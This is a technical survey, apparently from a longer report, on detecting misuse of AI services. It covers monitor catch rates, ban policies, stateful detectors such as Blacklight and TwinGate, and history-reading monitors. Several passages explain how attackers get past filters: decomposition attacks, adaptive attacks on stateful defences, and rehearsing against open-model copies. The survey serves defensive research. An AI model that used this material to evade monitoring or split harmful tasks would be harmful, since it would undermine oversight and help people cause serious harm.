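*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which is about automated checkers in software development, describes the independent formula as an upper bound that correlated checkers cannot reach. It gives a simple alternative for *K* checks that each miss a fault with probability *m*, where *ρ* is the correlation between them:

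chance that every check misses = m^K + ρ(m − m^K)

Three independent checkers that each miss 20% of faults will all miss the same fault 0.8% of the time. If their misses are perfectly correlated, they will all miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than a single checker. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each request, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 independent requests. A correlation of 0.1 lowers that chance to 90%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 52%. This is only one way to model correlation, and a provider would have to measure the real value.

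There is good evidence that a filter that misses one of an attacker's requests is more likely to miss others. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that attacks developed against a single question also worked on questions that weren't used to develop them. The requests in a harmful project can also look acceptable individually, as in the Trajectory Labs tests. If only ten of an attacker's 100 requests look suspicious, the chance of a catch is 40%.

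A provider can miss this problem if its tests pool everyone's requests instead of following each attacker over time, because the pooled catch rate is 5% in both versions of the example. In the 90/10 case, the monitor catches 5% of first requests but under 0.2% of sixth requests from attackers who have escaped so far, because it has already caught nearly everyone it could. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose a test that would probably expose this. They would ask several red teams, each with biologists and language-model experts, to get about 50 varied harmful requests through, and would accept the system only if each team had a very high chance of getting caught. To reduce shared misses, they suggest using monitors that differ from one another, so that one trick is unlikely to get past them all.

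### Whether the monitors must be robust

The argument began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had written that AI safety needed more research on robustness. O'Gara liked the plan but objected that it still relied on automated monitors, which attackers can also fool. Only having people read every request would avoid this problem. O'Gara estimated that reading 300 requests a month from a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, at 15 seconds each, would cost $6.25 at wages of $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour, compared with the $20 subscription price. A company would therefore want automated monitors to filter out most of the safe requests before human review, but published attacks often beat such monitors in 50% or even 100% of attempts.

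Greenblatt replied that this was the wrong thing to measure. An attack that evades the monitors 95% of the time is still caught 5% of the time, which is all the calculation requires. Greenblatt also suspected that the attackers in published work had been able to keep trying until something worked, whereas under the plan they would lose access first, ideally before they could tell that an attempt had failed. O'Gara conceded that a model as old as Claude 2 could probably catch 5% of harmful requests at a 0.1% false positive rate, but worried that later attacks, especially on models that accept images, might regularly succeed more than 95% of the time. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

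Later evidence partly supports both of them. Repeated sampling clearly raises an attacker's success, because the best of many tries beats the average one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers only after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's only after about 800,000, with many flags along the way. It advises providers to monitor patterns across requests. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they think the repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

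This supports Greenblatt's point about repeated attempts, because the attack was conspicuous while the researchers were developing it. But O'Gara's objection applies to the finished attack. Someone with a working universal jailbreak no longer needs to search, so the flags raised during the search can prevent its use only if the provider noticed them at the time and repaired the filter. The problem is worse when people share what they find.

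Attackers can also practise on open models, which they run on their own computers where no provider can monitor them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris account for this by letting their red teams build a copy of the defences from open models and experiment on it. How much this practice helps depends on how well attacks developed on the copy work on the real system. Davies and colleagues write that attacks developed only on a copy typically do worse than attacks that can query the real target, though their example comes from image recognition. Keeping the details of the monitors secret should widen that gap, but a limit on attempts doesn't restrict practice outside the provider's system.

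Visible blocks also give attackers feedback, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris admit that rejecting or rerouting moderately suspicious requests would allow some trial and error. The alternative is to answer the request and flag it silently, which means giving possibly dangerous help to someone the provider already suspects. Most providers would presumably rather block the worst biological requests, even though the attacker learns something from the block.

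### From a flag to a ban

The third premise is that a confirmed catch ends access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a policy close to this: when the company determines that someone has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. But "immediately" counts from the end of the review, and the attacker may keep working until then. If the attacker can send *d* more requests while waiting, the monitor has to catch one of the earlier ones:

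chance of stopping the attacker in time = 1 − 0.95^(100 − d)

A delay of 50 requests lowers the chance from 99.4% to 92%, and a delay of 90 requests lowers it to 40%. Someone in a hurry could send 90 requests in an afternoon. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. This almost removes the delay, but innocent users also lose access, at least temporarily, before anyone has looked at their case.

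Under its published rules for developers, OpenAI acts more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access. An attacker who sent 15 requests a day could make 105 in that week, though some would presumably return errors. The delay is reasonable because the organisation may be an innocent company that needs time to find the one customer responsible.

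Expert reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the harmful requests the monitor passes to them, the effective catch rate is 2.5%, and the chance of stopping an attacker who needs 100 requests falls to 92%, even with no delay.

### If many people try

Even the original 99.4% isn't very reassuring when there are many attackers. With 200 of them acting independently, the chance that at least one finishes is:

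1 − 0.994^200 ≈ 70%

Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves and answer that the provider should tighten its policy as cases mount. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build a bioweapon with the provider's models, the provider would have to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable, for instance by paying for more human review and charging customers more.

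If misses are independent, this works well. The monitor catches about 168 attackers for every one who finishes, so when attackers come one after another, the chance that the first four all get caught is nearly 98%. This gives the provider time to respond, and it needs only a modest improvement. At a catch rate of 9.4%, the chance that any of 200 attackers finishes is about 1%.

The rule almost always fails when misses are correlated. In the 90/10 example, nine attackers succeed for every one the monitor catches, so the chance of four catches before the first success is 1 in 10,000. The reliability of a rule based on the number of known cases therefore depends on the provider's evidence about the people it didn't catch.

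It is hard to say how many people try. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons and poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Many of these users were probably curious or writing fiction, and asking how to make a weapon is far from building one. Still, planning for 200 attackers no longer seems excessive. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but this figure doesn't help much because it covers violations of every kind, including using the service from an unsupported country.

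A Korean newspaper's account of the same investigation, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), adds that OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not notify investigators. A trigger that counted open FBI investigations would have missed all of these cases. A provider that wants to use such a rule would do better to count cases its own reviewers have confirmed.

### The same sum for innocent users

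Innocent users also become more likely to be flagged as they send more requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, compared with 39% in the earlier example at half that rate. A single flag can therefore justify a review but not a ban, which is how Greenblatt and Shlegeris use it. OpenAI similarly tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

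However, review takes a lot of expert time. A service with ten million requests a day would send 10,000 of them to reviewers, which at five minutes each is over 800 hours of reading every day. A separate, more expensive biology model makes sense partly because far fewer requests would go through it.

A provider could save time by waiting for several flags before it acts. The table compares an attacker who sends 100 harmful requests, each with a 5% chance of a flag, with an innocent user who sends 1,000 requests at 0.1% each.

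| Flags needed before the provider acts | Attackers it acts against | Innocent users it acts against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 26% |
| 3 | 88% | 8% |
| 4 | 74% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.4% |

Waiting for a third flag spares most innocent users but lets 12% of attackers through instead of 0.6%. That threshold might be reasonable for a warning or a second look, but it would be terrible for an automatic ban because it would still catch 8% of innocent users, which is many people in a large customer base.

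The table also assumes that all innocent users have the same flag rate. A security specialist with a flag rate of 1% would have a 99.7% chance of collecting at least three flags in 1,000 requests. A busy user will eventually reach any fixed count. The sequential test described earlier handles this better because each request that passes the filter counts in the user's favour.

### Three kinds of budget

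A provider can limit attempts in several ways that are easy to confuse. It can cap how many requests an account sends per hour, how many blocked requests an account can make before the provider intervenes, or how many harmful attempts it tolerates in total across all accounts.

An hourly cap slows everyone equally. Its main use against attackers is to limit what they can do during a review, but it does this poorly by itself. With a cap of ten requests an hour and a two-day review, an attacker could still send 480 requests, nearly five times the number in the original calculation. Keeping the total below 20 would mean allowing fewer than ten requests a day, which few paying customers would accept. An hourly cap also doesn't limit how many requests a patient attacker can eventually send. At 1,000 requests an hour, the 660,000 queries in the UK institute's test would take less than a month.

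A limit on blocked requests is much more selective, because most people never have a request blocked. It restricts how often an attacker can learn from failure. OpenAI's rule for GPT-5, which includes a warning and a grace period, works roughly this way. But the limit counts only requests that the filter catches, so it doesn't affect an attacker whose requests all pass. Specialists may also reach it in their ordinary work. Because the count starts again with each new account, the limit restrains a person only to the extent that the provider can link their accounts.

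The total across all accounts matters most when the harm comes from many small contributions. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think cybercrime is like this. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model that is no better than they are does damage mainly by making their work cheaper. They estimate that keeping harmful requests below 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage under $100 million, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request. If 10,000 hackers made ten requests each, they would reach that limit, although no single account would look like a heavy abuser. The provider can notice this by estimating the total, without identifying each hacker. If the estimate gets too high, it can impose stricter measures on everyone, such as identity checks.

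That estimate is hard to get. In a billion requests, a false positive rate of 0.1% per request produces a million false flags, ten times the budget. The provider therefore can't simply count flags. People would have to read a random sample of them to work out what share is real, and the sample would still leave out any attempts the monitor didn't flag.

### Bans as a cost in time

A ban is rarely as final as the counting argument assumes, since people can come back. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a ban as a delay. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper is for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. When a user keeps making suspicious requests,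 the company temporarily suspends the account. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A person reviews the most serious cases and reports the user to the authorities.

The company measures its safeguards by paying a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how long this takes. When red-teamers would have lost an account, the company tells them and adds time to their score instead of banning them, because real bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. To determine how much time to add, a second red team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

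The result is a curve that gives the time *E(r)* an attacker spends on evading the safeguards in order to get *r* requests answered. If an attacker with an unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

The attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. Clymer and colleagues combine this with experts' estimates of how long attackers are willing to persist, how many attempts occur in a year and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They use these to calculate the expected harm per year, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without the model.

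The value of a monitor with a low catch rate depends on how hard it is for banned attackers to return. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests, makes ten a day, and has a 5% chance of being banned for each one. If the attacker returns after every ban, they will be banned about five times. When a new account takes a few hours to set up, the bans add roughly a day to a ten-day project and deter almost nobody. When it takes two weeks, they add 70 days, and many people will presumably give up.

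The model also has to allow for safeguards that suddenly fail, for example because someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative numbers and found that the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A company that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. The researchers chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. UK AISI co-wrote the paper, and its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the method as one possible approach.

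Like the counting argument, the safety case depends on attackers needing many requests. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open what to do about threats that develop faster than a company can respond. Banning the account afterwards does little against those threats, so the filter has to stop the request itself.

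## Spotting attacks by the similarity of successive requests

Unlike a limit on attempts, which only counts requests, the first stateful detectors compared them. They protected image classifiers by looking for nearly identical pictures sent again and again, which hardly anyone sends except an attacker searching for a weak point. This worked extremely well for a few years. The method is harder to apply to text, because innocent users often send similar requests and attackers can vary the wording of theirs.

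### Why a search produces near-copies

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier return the wrong label. Someone who has a copy of the classifier can calculate which changes push it towards a mistake. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's replies, so they have to find those changes by experiment, making small alterations and checking how the replies differ.

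The changes must be small because nearby test points give a much better estimate of the direction than distant ones, and because the finished picture has to look like the original. Each reply gives the attacker very little information, so the search takes thousands of queries. They therefore send a long run of pictures that differ from one another far less than ordinary users' pictures do.

### The 2019 detector

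Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for a service whose users all have accounts. It stores each account's recent queries and handles a new one in four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest stored pictures from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
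3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.
4. The provider cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another.

The encoder is there because raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel, although the photograph still shows the same dog. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures, to make this quantity small:

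‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of two versions of one picture, e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different pictures, and m is a chosen margin. The first term pulls the encodings of the same picture together, and the second pushes the encodings of different pictures apart until they are at least m apart.

To set the threshold, they treated the classifier's whole training set, in random order, as requests from innocent users, and allowed 0.1% of these requests to be flagged. Comparing each request with more neighbours permits a stricter threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levels off at around 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays detection, since the detector can't flag anything until an account has sent that many pictures.

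Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. They ran two well-known attacks until each found an adversarial example, and counted the detections. The NES attack needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off one detection for every 51 queries, so the detector caught the attacker almost as early as it could. Since an attacker loses an account with each detection, producing a single altered picture would have used up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

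Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector with disguised queries. The most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time but still used up 97 accounts on average. The same disguise would have used up only 12 against a version of the detector that compared raw pixels, which shows how much the encoder contributed. Needing 97 accounts is a serious obstacle if each one requires a new credit card, but probably not if each requires only an email address.

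According to the paper, the method works only against attackers who need a mistake near a particular picture. It can't stop someone who would accept any mistake, since the classifier was 92% accurate and such a person could expect to find an error after about 13 ordinary pictures. It also can't detect an attack developed entirely on the attacker's own copy of a similar model.

### Blacklight

Three years later, Li, Shan and colleagues objected in *Blacklight* that cancelling accounts only slows down a persistent attacker. In their example, an attacker who opened a new account after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Their system, also called Blacklight, ignores accounts. It compares each query with earlier queries from all users and, if it finds a match, rejects the query instead of banning the sender.

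On a desktop server, the 2019 method took about 12 seconds per query when all traffic went into one store of a million pictures. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds because it compares short fingerprints. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, with a secret random offset, so that tiny changes mostly disappear. It then slides a 20-value window along the row of values and applies a one-way hash to each window, turning it into a code that nobody can reverse. A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 codes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 numerically largest as the fingerprint. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these 50 match those of any stored picture.

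Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image-classification tasks. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 8 queries, though the slow Boundary Attack took between 18 and 42. When it rejected the queries it had detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rates for requests were low as well:

| Innocent pictures | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| One million pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 0.37% |
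| Flickr photographs that share a keyword, average of 20 keywords | 0.37% |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 1.74% |

For the Flickr and YouTube tests, Li and colleagues first removed pictures that were identical pixel for pixel, which a live service would receive all the time. They also mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. At that volume, a rate of 0.37% would mean that Blacklight rejects roughly 1.1 million innocent images daily. This is more tolerable because Blacklight rejects queries and leaves accounts alone, so each mistake denies an innocent user only one answer.

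### The price of a looser match

A detector that accepts looser matches can catch attackers who spread their queries out, but it also catches more innocent people. Li and colleagues tried a standard image-matching hash designed to recognise a picture after substantial editing, and it flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved two theorems about this trade-off. The simpler one concerns a detector that rounds each number and looks for exact matches. The general one concerns any detector that flags two requests when their encodings lie within a distance τ of each other. It assumes that encoding stretches distances by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U, and that the attacker adds a random change δ to an innocent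 picture. M is the average distance between two innocent pictures, and α is the false positive rate. The proof has three steps:

1. The detector can catch the altered picture only if the change is small enough, which means ‖δ‖ ≤ τ / K_L.
2. Any two innocent pictures within τ / K_U of each other cause a false alarm.
3. Pictures can't exceed their average distance too often, so keeping false alarms down to α forces τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − α).

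Putting the first and third steps together gives:

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

A lower false positive rate α or a more spread-out attack shrinks the distance on the right-hand side. But at the false positive rates a provider would tolerate, lowering α has little effect. Going from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the distance by less than 1%.

The theorem is more informative about the spread of the attack. A random change to thousands of pixels has an almost constant length. The ceiling on detection therefore stays near 100% while that length is below the distance on the right-hand side, and drops sharply towards zero once the length exceeds it. Apart from the stretching factor, that distance is roughly the typical gap between two innocent pictures. So similarity no longer reveals an attack when the attacker's requests are about as far apart as everyone else's.

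Hooda and colleagues found that the false positive rate had a much stronger effect in their experiments than the theorem requires. They tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and a rival system, PIHA, on up to a million pictures from each of two collections. At every setting, catching more attack queries meant accepting more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the attack's queries spread out.

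Their α also applies to a single pair of innocent pictures, while a system like Blacklight makes a million comparisons for each request. To flag only 0.1% of innocent requests, assuming the comparisons are independent, it can accidentally match no more than about one innocent pair in a billion. A detector that searches all traffic must therefore be extremely strict about what counts as a near-copy.

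*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, raised the success rate against leading stateful systems from almost 0% to almost 100%. This result makes it hard to argue that similarity alone is enough to detect attacks.

### The order of the scores

One response is to accept loose matches and then use a second kind of evidence to remove the false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores for this. Stills from a security camera look nearly identical, but the classifier's confidence in its label should vary randomly from one still to the next. In an attack, each query depends on the reply to an earlier one, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction.

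Their detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. It then lists the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to the first picture, in order of arrival, and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k)

Here *n* is the number of scores in the series, r_k is the correlation between scores *k* places apart, and the sum runs over the first few values of *k*. If the scores are in random order, Q will usually be small. The detector flags the group if a Q at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

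On ImageNet, with camera stills mixed into the innocent traffic, the new detector caught all the attack queries with a false positive rate of 0.06, while Blacklight caught 91% with a false positive rate of 0.42. (The paper's wording suggests that these rates are the share of flags that were wrong, but they look more like the share of innocent requests flagged.) When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight for the highest accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries.

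A second test used whole sequences of 50 queries and is easier to interpret. Both detectors caught all 100 attacks. Of the 300 innocent sequences (random pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera stills), Blacklight flagged 190 and the new detector flagged none. Lee and colleagues also tried two versions of one of the 2023 adaptive attacks, with a limit of 50,000 queries. These succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, a less dramatic result than the earlier one. Neither version succeeded against the new detector's similarity stage.

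The new detector gains this accuracy by examining more queries before it decides. It needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, where Blacklight usually needs fewer than ten. It also assumes that the scores of innocent queries don't drift over time. That held for the camera feed in the test, but might not for a camera pointed at a street as night falls.

An AI provider could run the same test on a safety filter's scores for a series of similar requests, since it sees those scores even when the user doesn't. A steady fall would suggest that the user is learning what the filter tolerates. But the scores would also fall when an engineer adds true context to a blocked question, because each version is clearer and safer than the last. Drifting scores distinguish attackers from cameras when the inputs are images, but with language they might only distinguish people who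 respond to feedback from machines that don't.

### What carries over to language models

A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original the way an adversarial image does, because the attacker wants an answer and doesn't care what the request looks like. In that respect, the attacker is closer to someone who would accept any mistake from an image classifier, and the 2019 detector wasn't meant to stop that kind of attacker.

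*Blacklight* does include a test on text, in which it detected three attacks on film reviews by the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49% for requests. But those attacks, like attacks on pictures, made small changes to a fixed input to change a classifier's verdict, so they produced near-copies. Results on malware suggest that a defence's success on one kind of data may not carry over to another. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that, on Android apps, attackers got past three earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. The paper's own system, designed for malware, let through about 18% of attacks at worst.

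Automated attacks on language models probably leave many near-identical requests. The one that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, and a search that long seems bound to repeat itself. But a person with twenty different ideas for getting round a filter may write twenty requests that share almost no words.

Innocent traffic also contains many near-identical requests. A company that summarises customer complaints might send the same 400-word instruction 10,000 times, each time with a different 50-word complaint. Any two of those requests share about 89% of their text, probably more than two rewordings of a blocked question do. Software also resends requests when a connection fails, and people press "regenerate" when they dislike an answer.

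A provider can discard exact duplicates, as Li and colleagues did, and can compare only the part of a template that changes. But the second method could miss someone who tests one jailbreak technique on several topics, because the evidence is in the part that stays the same.

### Matching by purpose

The next step is to compare the purposes of requests. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. The pieces may share nothing but their purpose. TwinGate assumes the worst case for the provider, an anonymous stream of requests with no accounts.

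TwinGate uses two encoders. One is an ordinary language encoder that measures similarity of wording. Sun and colleagues trained the other to place pieces of the same harmful task close together and to keep innocent requests away from them, without clustering the innocent requests. TwinGate first checks whether a new request is worded almost the same as an earlier one and, if so, gives it the same verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second encoder places it close enough to any stored request.

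Blacklight treats a near-copy as proof of an attack, whereas TwinGate lets a near-copy of an approved request through without further checks. Sun and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce false alarms, and it suits traffic with many templates and retries. The drawback is that when TwinGate approves a request by mistake, near-copies of that request also go through.

TwinGate was trained and tested on 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks, and the test tasks were kept out of the training data. It blocked at least one piece of 77% of the harmful tasks, with a false positive rate of under 0.2% for individual requests. On average, the first block came at the 2.65th piece, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Requiring two matching requests before a block lowered the share of tasks caught to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. Blocking one piece doesn't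 necessarily stop the attacker, so 77% is a generous estimate of how often TwinGate would prevent harm.

Four months later, Sun was also the lead author of a much more pessimistic paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). Sun, Zhao and colleagues collected 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for exactly the same pieces of work that the attackers needed. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tested either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. For types of task that a defence had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

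The innocent requests explain much of the difference. TwinGate's false positive rate was measured on general traffic, most of which looks nothing like an attack. When an innocent user and an attacker ask for the same thing, no measure of similarity can tell them apart. Doing so requires information about who else is asking and whether the answers reach the same person, which is mainly a problem of linking accounts.

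### Reading the history instead of measuring it

If a provider knows which requests belong together, it can ask another language model whether they add up to something harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared several ways of doing this. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, that Claude refused to answer, and that several less guarded models gave the same answer to. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The researchers then had a model split these questions into harmless-looking pieces. For comparison, they also split up questions on related subjects that leading models answer without objection.

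A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a standard safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on single pieces, and training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76.

The next tests classified users instead of single requests. The simplest method reads a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100. It worked when about half of a user's requests were harmful but failed when harmful requests were rare, because the older ones were no longer among those it read. A better method selects the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and asks a model to look for a pattern in them. This raised the score of Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the small trained classifier only from 0.76 to 0.79. A user's history seems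 to help mostly when the model reading it is good at reasoning. Even then, the false positive rate for users rose sharply as the share of harmful requests fell.

This method selects requests by how suspicious they are and doesn't measure their similarity. A template that someone uses 10,000 times therefore takes up no space unless the filter rates it as suspicious.

Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark was discussed in relation to base rates, tested monitors that read a conversation between a user and an AI agent as it unfolds. Each harmful task was split into 3 to 13 pieces. The table gives results for four monitors that use the same underlying model. The third column gives results with a false positive rate of up to 10%, measured per conversation. The last column shows how often the monitor raised its first flag after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete.

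| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out key passages, then judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

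Detection clearly improves when a monitor reads the history. The poor timing comes almost entirely from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. Early flags are a serious problem for a monitor that cuts off the conversation, but less so for an account's record, where each flag is one piece of evidence among many.

Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. The benchmark counts those flags as errors because no harm followed. They may still be useful for detecting probing, since a refused request is an attempt and it is worth knowing what the user does next.

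### Combining similarity with the filter's decisions

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses one template to send 200 requests for product descriptions, and the filter blocks none of them. On another account, the filter blocks a question, the user rewords it 20 times, and only the last rewording gets through.

| | Shop | User who rewords |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 21 |
| Requests with at least 50 earlier near-copies | 150 | 0 |
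| Blocks | 0 | 20 |
| Rewordings sent after a block | 0 | 20 |

A rule like the 2019 one, which requires 50 near neighbours, would flag the shop 150 times and never flag the other user. Counting blocks ranks the two accounts correctly, but 20 blocks of similar requests aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence. The user's decision to try again after each block is better evidence. The shop made no such decisions, so its near-copies aren't evidence of probing.

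Suppose that an innocent user tries another wording after 60% of blocks and a prober after 95%. The chance of 20 further attempts in a row is then:

- for a prober: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%
- for an innocent user: 0.60^20 ≈ 0.004%

The likelihood ratio is about 9,800. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a prober, there is a roughly even chance that this one does. The engineer who reworded her question three times has a ratio of only 4, so her chance of being a prober is about 1 in 2,500.

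Checking only the requests that follow a block also allows a much looser similarity measure, which can recognise a rewording that shares few words with the original. If a detector compares each request with a million others, one accidental match in a billion pairs gives a false positive on about one request in 1,000. If it compares each request with only five blocked ones from the same account, it can have one accidental match in 5,000 pairs for the same false positive rate. Some of this advantage disappears in practice, because one person's requests tend to be about similar things.

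The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that all innocent users try again after 60% of blocks, because some people are much more stubborn. If just 1% of innocent users try again after 90% of blocks, the likelihood ratio falls from 9,800 to about 290, and the chance that the account belongs to a prober falls from about 50% to under 3%. Nearly all the innocent users who reach 20 rewordings come from that stubborn 1%, so a provider has to measure how they behave before it relies on such a rule. It could do so using refusals unrelated to safety, such as refusals of requests for a feature the model lacks, because almost everyone who keeps trying in those cases is innocent.

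## When detectors disagree about the same request

A provider can look for signs of probing in a single request, without comparing it to others, by running two detectors on it. If both detectors are reasonably good, they will both pass an ordinary request and flag a plainly dangerous one. Disagreement between them suggests that the request is either ambiguous or designed to fool one of them.

Two detectors that raise few false alarms will rarely disagree about innocent requests. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, they can disagree on at most 0.2% of them. How often they disagree on attacks has to be measured, and it depends heavily on which two detectors the provider compares.

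### Which detectors to compare

The most obvious pair of detectors to compare is a cheap filter and a stronger one. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges that the first stage escalates. This is by design, so those disagreements mean very little. It would be more interesting if the strong filter flagged something the weak one had passed, but a cascade never produces this result because the strong filter runs only on what the weak one escalates. For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would also run the expensive monitors on a random sample of all requests, which would reveal some of these cases.

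A provider can also compare a filter that reads the request with one that reads the answer. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied published attacks to 417 harmful prompts and measured how often various filters flagged the prompt, the answer or neither. The table shows results derived from their figures for one automated attack and one filter, Llama Guard.

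| Model under attack | Attack succeeded | Only prompt flagged | Only answer flagged | Both flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 70% | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 15% | 4% | 72% | 9% |

The attack and the filter are the same in both rows, but the split rate is 71% in one and 19% in the other. The attack usually failed on Llama-2, so the answers contained little for the filter to flag. A flagged prompt with a clean answer therefore often means a failed attempt, which is still worth recording for the account.

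A clean prompt with a flagged answer is more worrying. When an attack disguised its requests, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the prompts sent to Llama-3.1-8B and 24% of the answers. Innocent users will sometimes produce the same pattern when a model's answer goes beyond what they asked for. Anthropic's newer classifier evaluates the prompt and answer together, so it doesn't give a separate verdict on each. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, it scores the prompt alone before it scores the growing answer, so a provider could still compare the earlier score with the later ones.

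The last pair is the model's own refusal training and a filter on its output. If a model trained to refuse dangerous requests gives an answer that the filter flags, either the training failed or the filter flagged a harmless answer.

### Why the detectors have to differ

Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted their monitors to be as varied as possible. In the Redwood Research plan, the monitors could use different base models, one less capable than the monitored model and one equally capable, and could be trained on different data. Some would receive only the request and others only the answer. Some would get a copy with random parts left out or paraphrased, which makes it harder to find a wording that evades them. But a monitor with less information is also worse at its normal job. To save money, the provider might run only a random selection of the monitors on each request.

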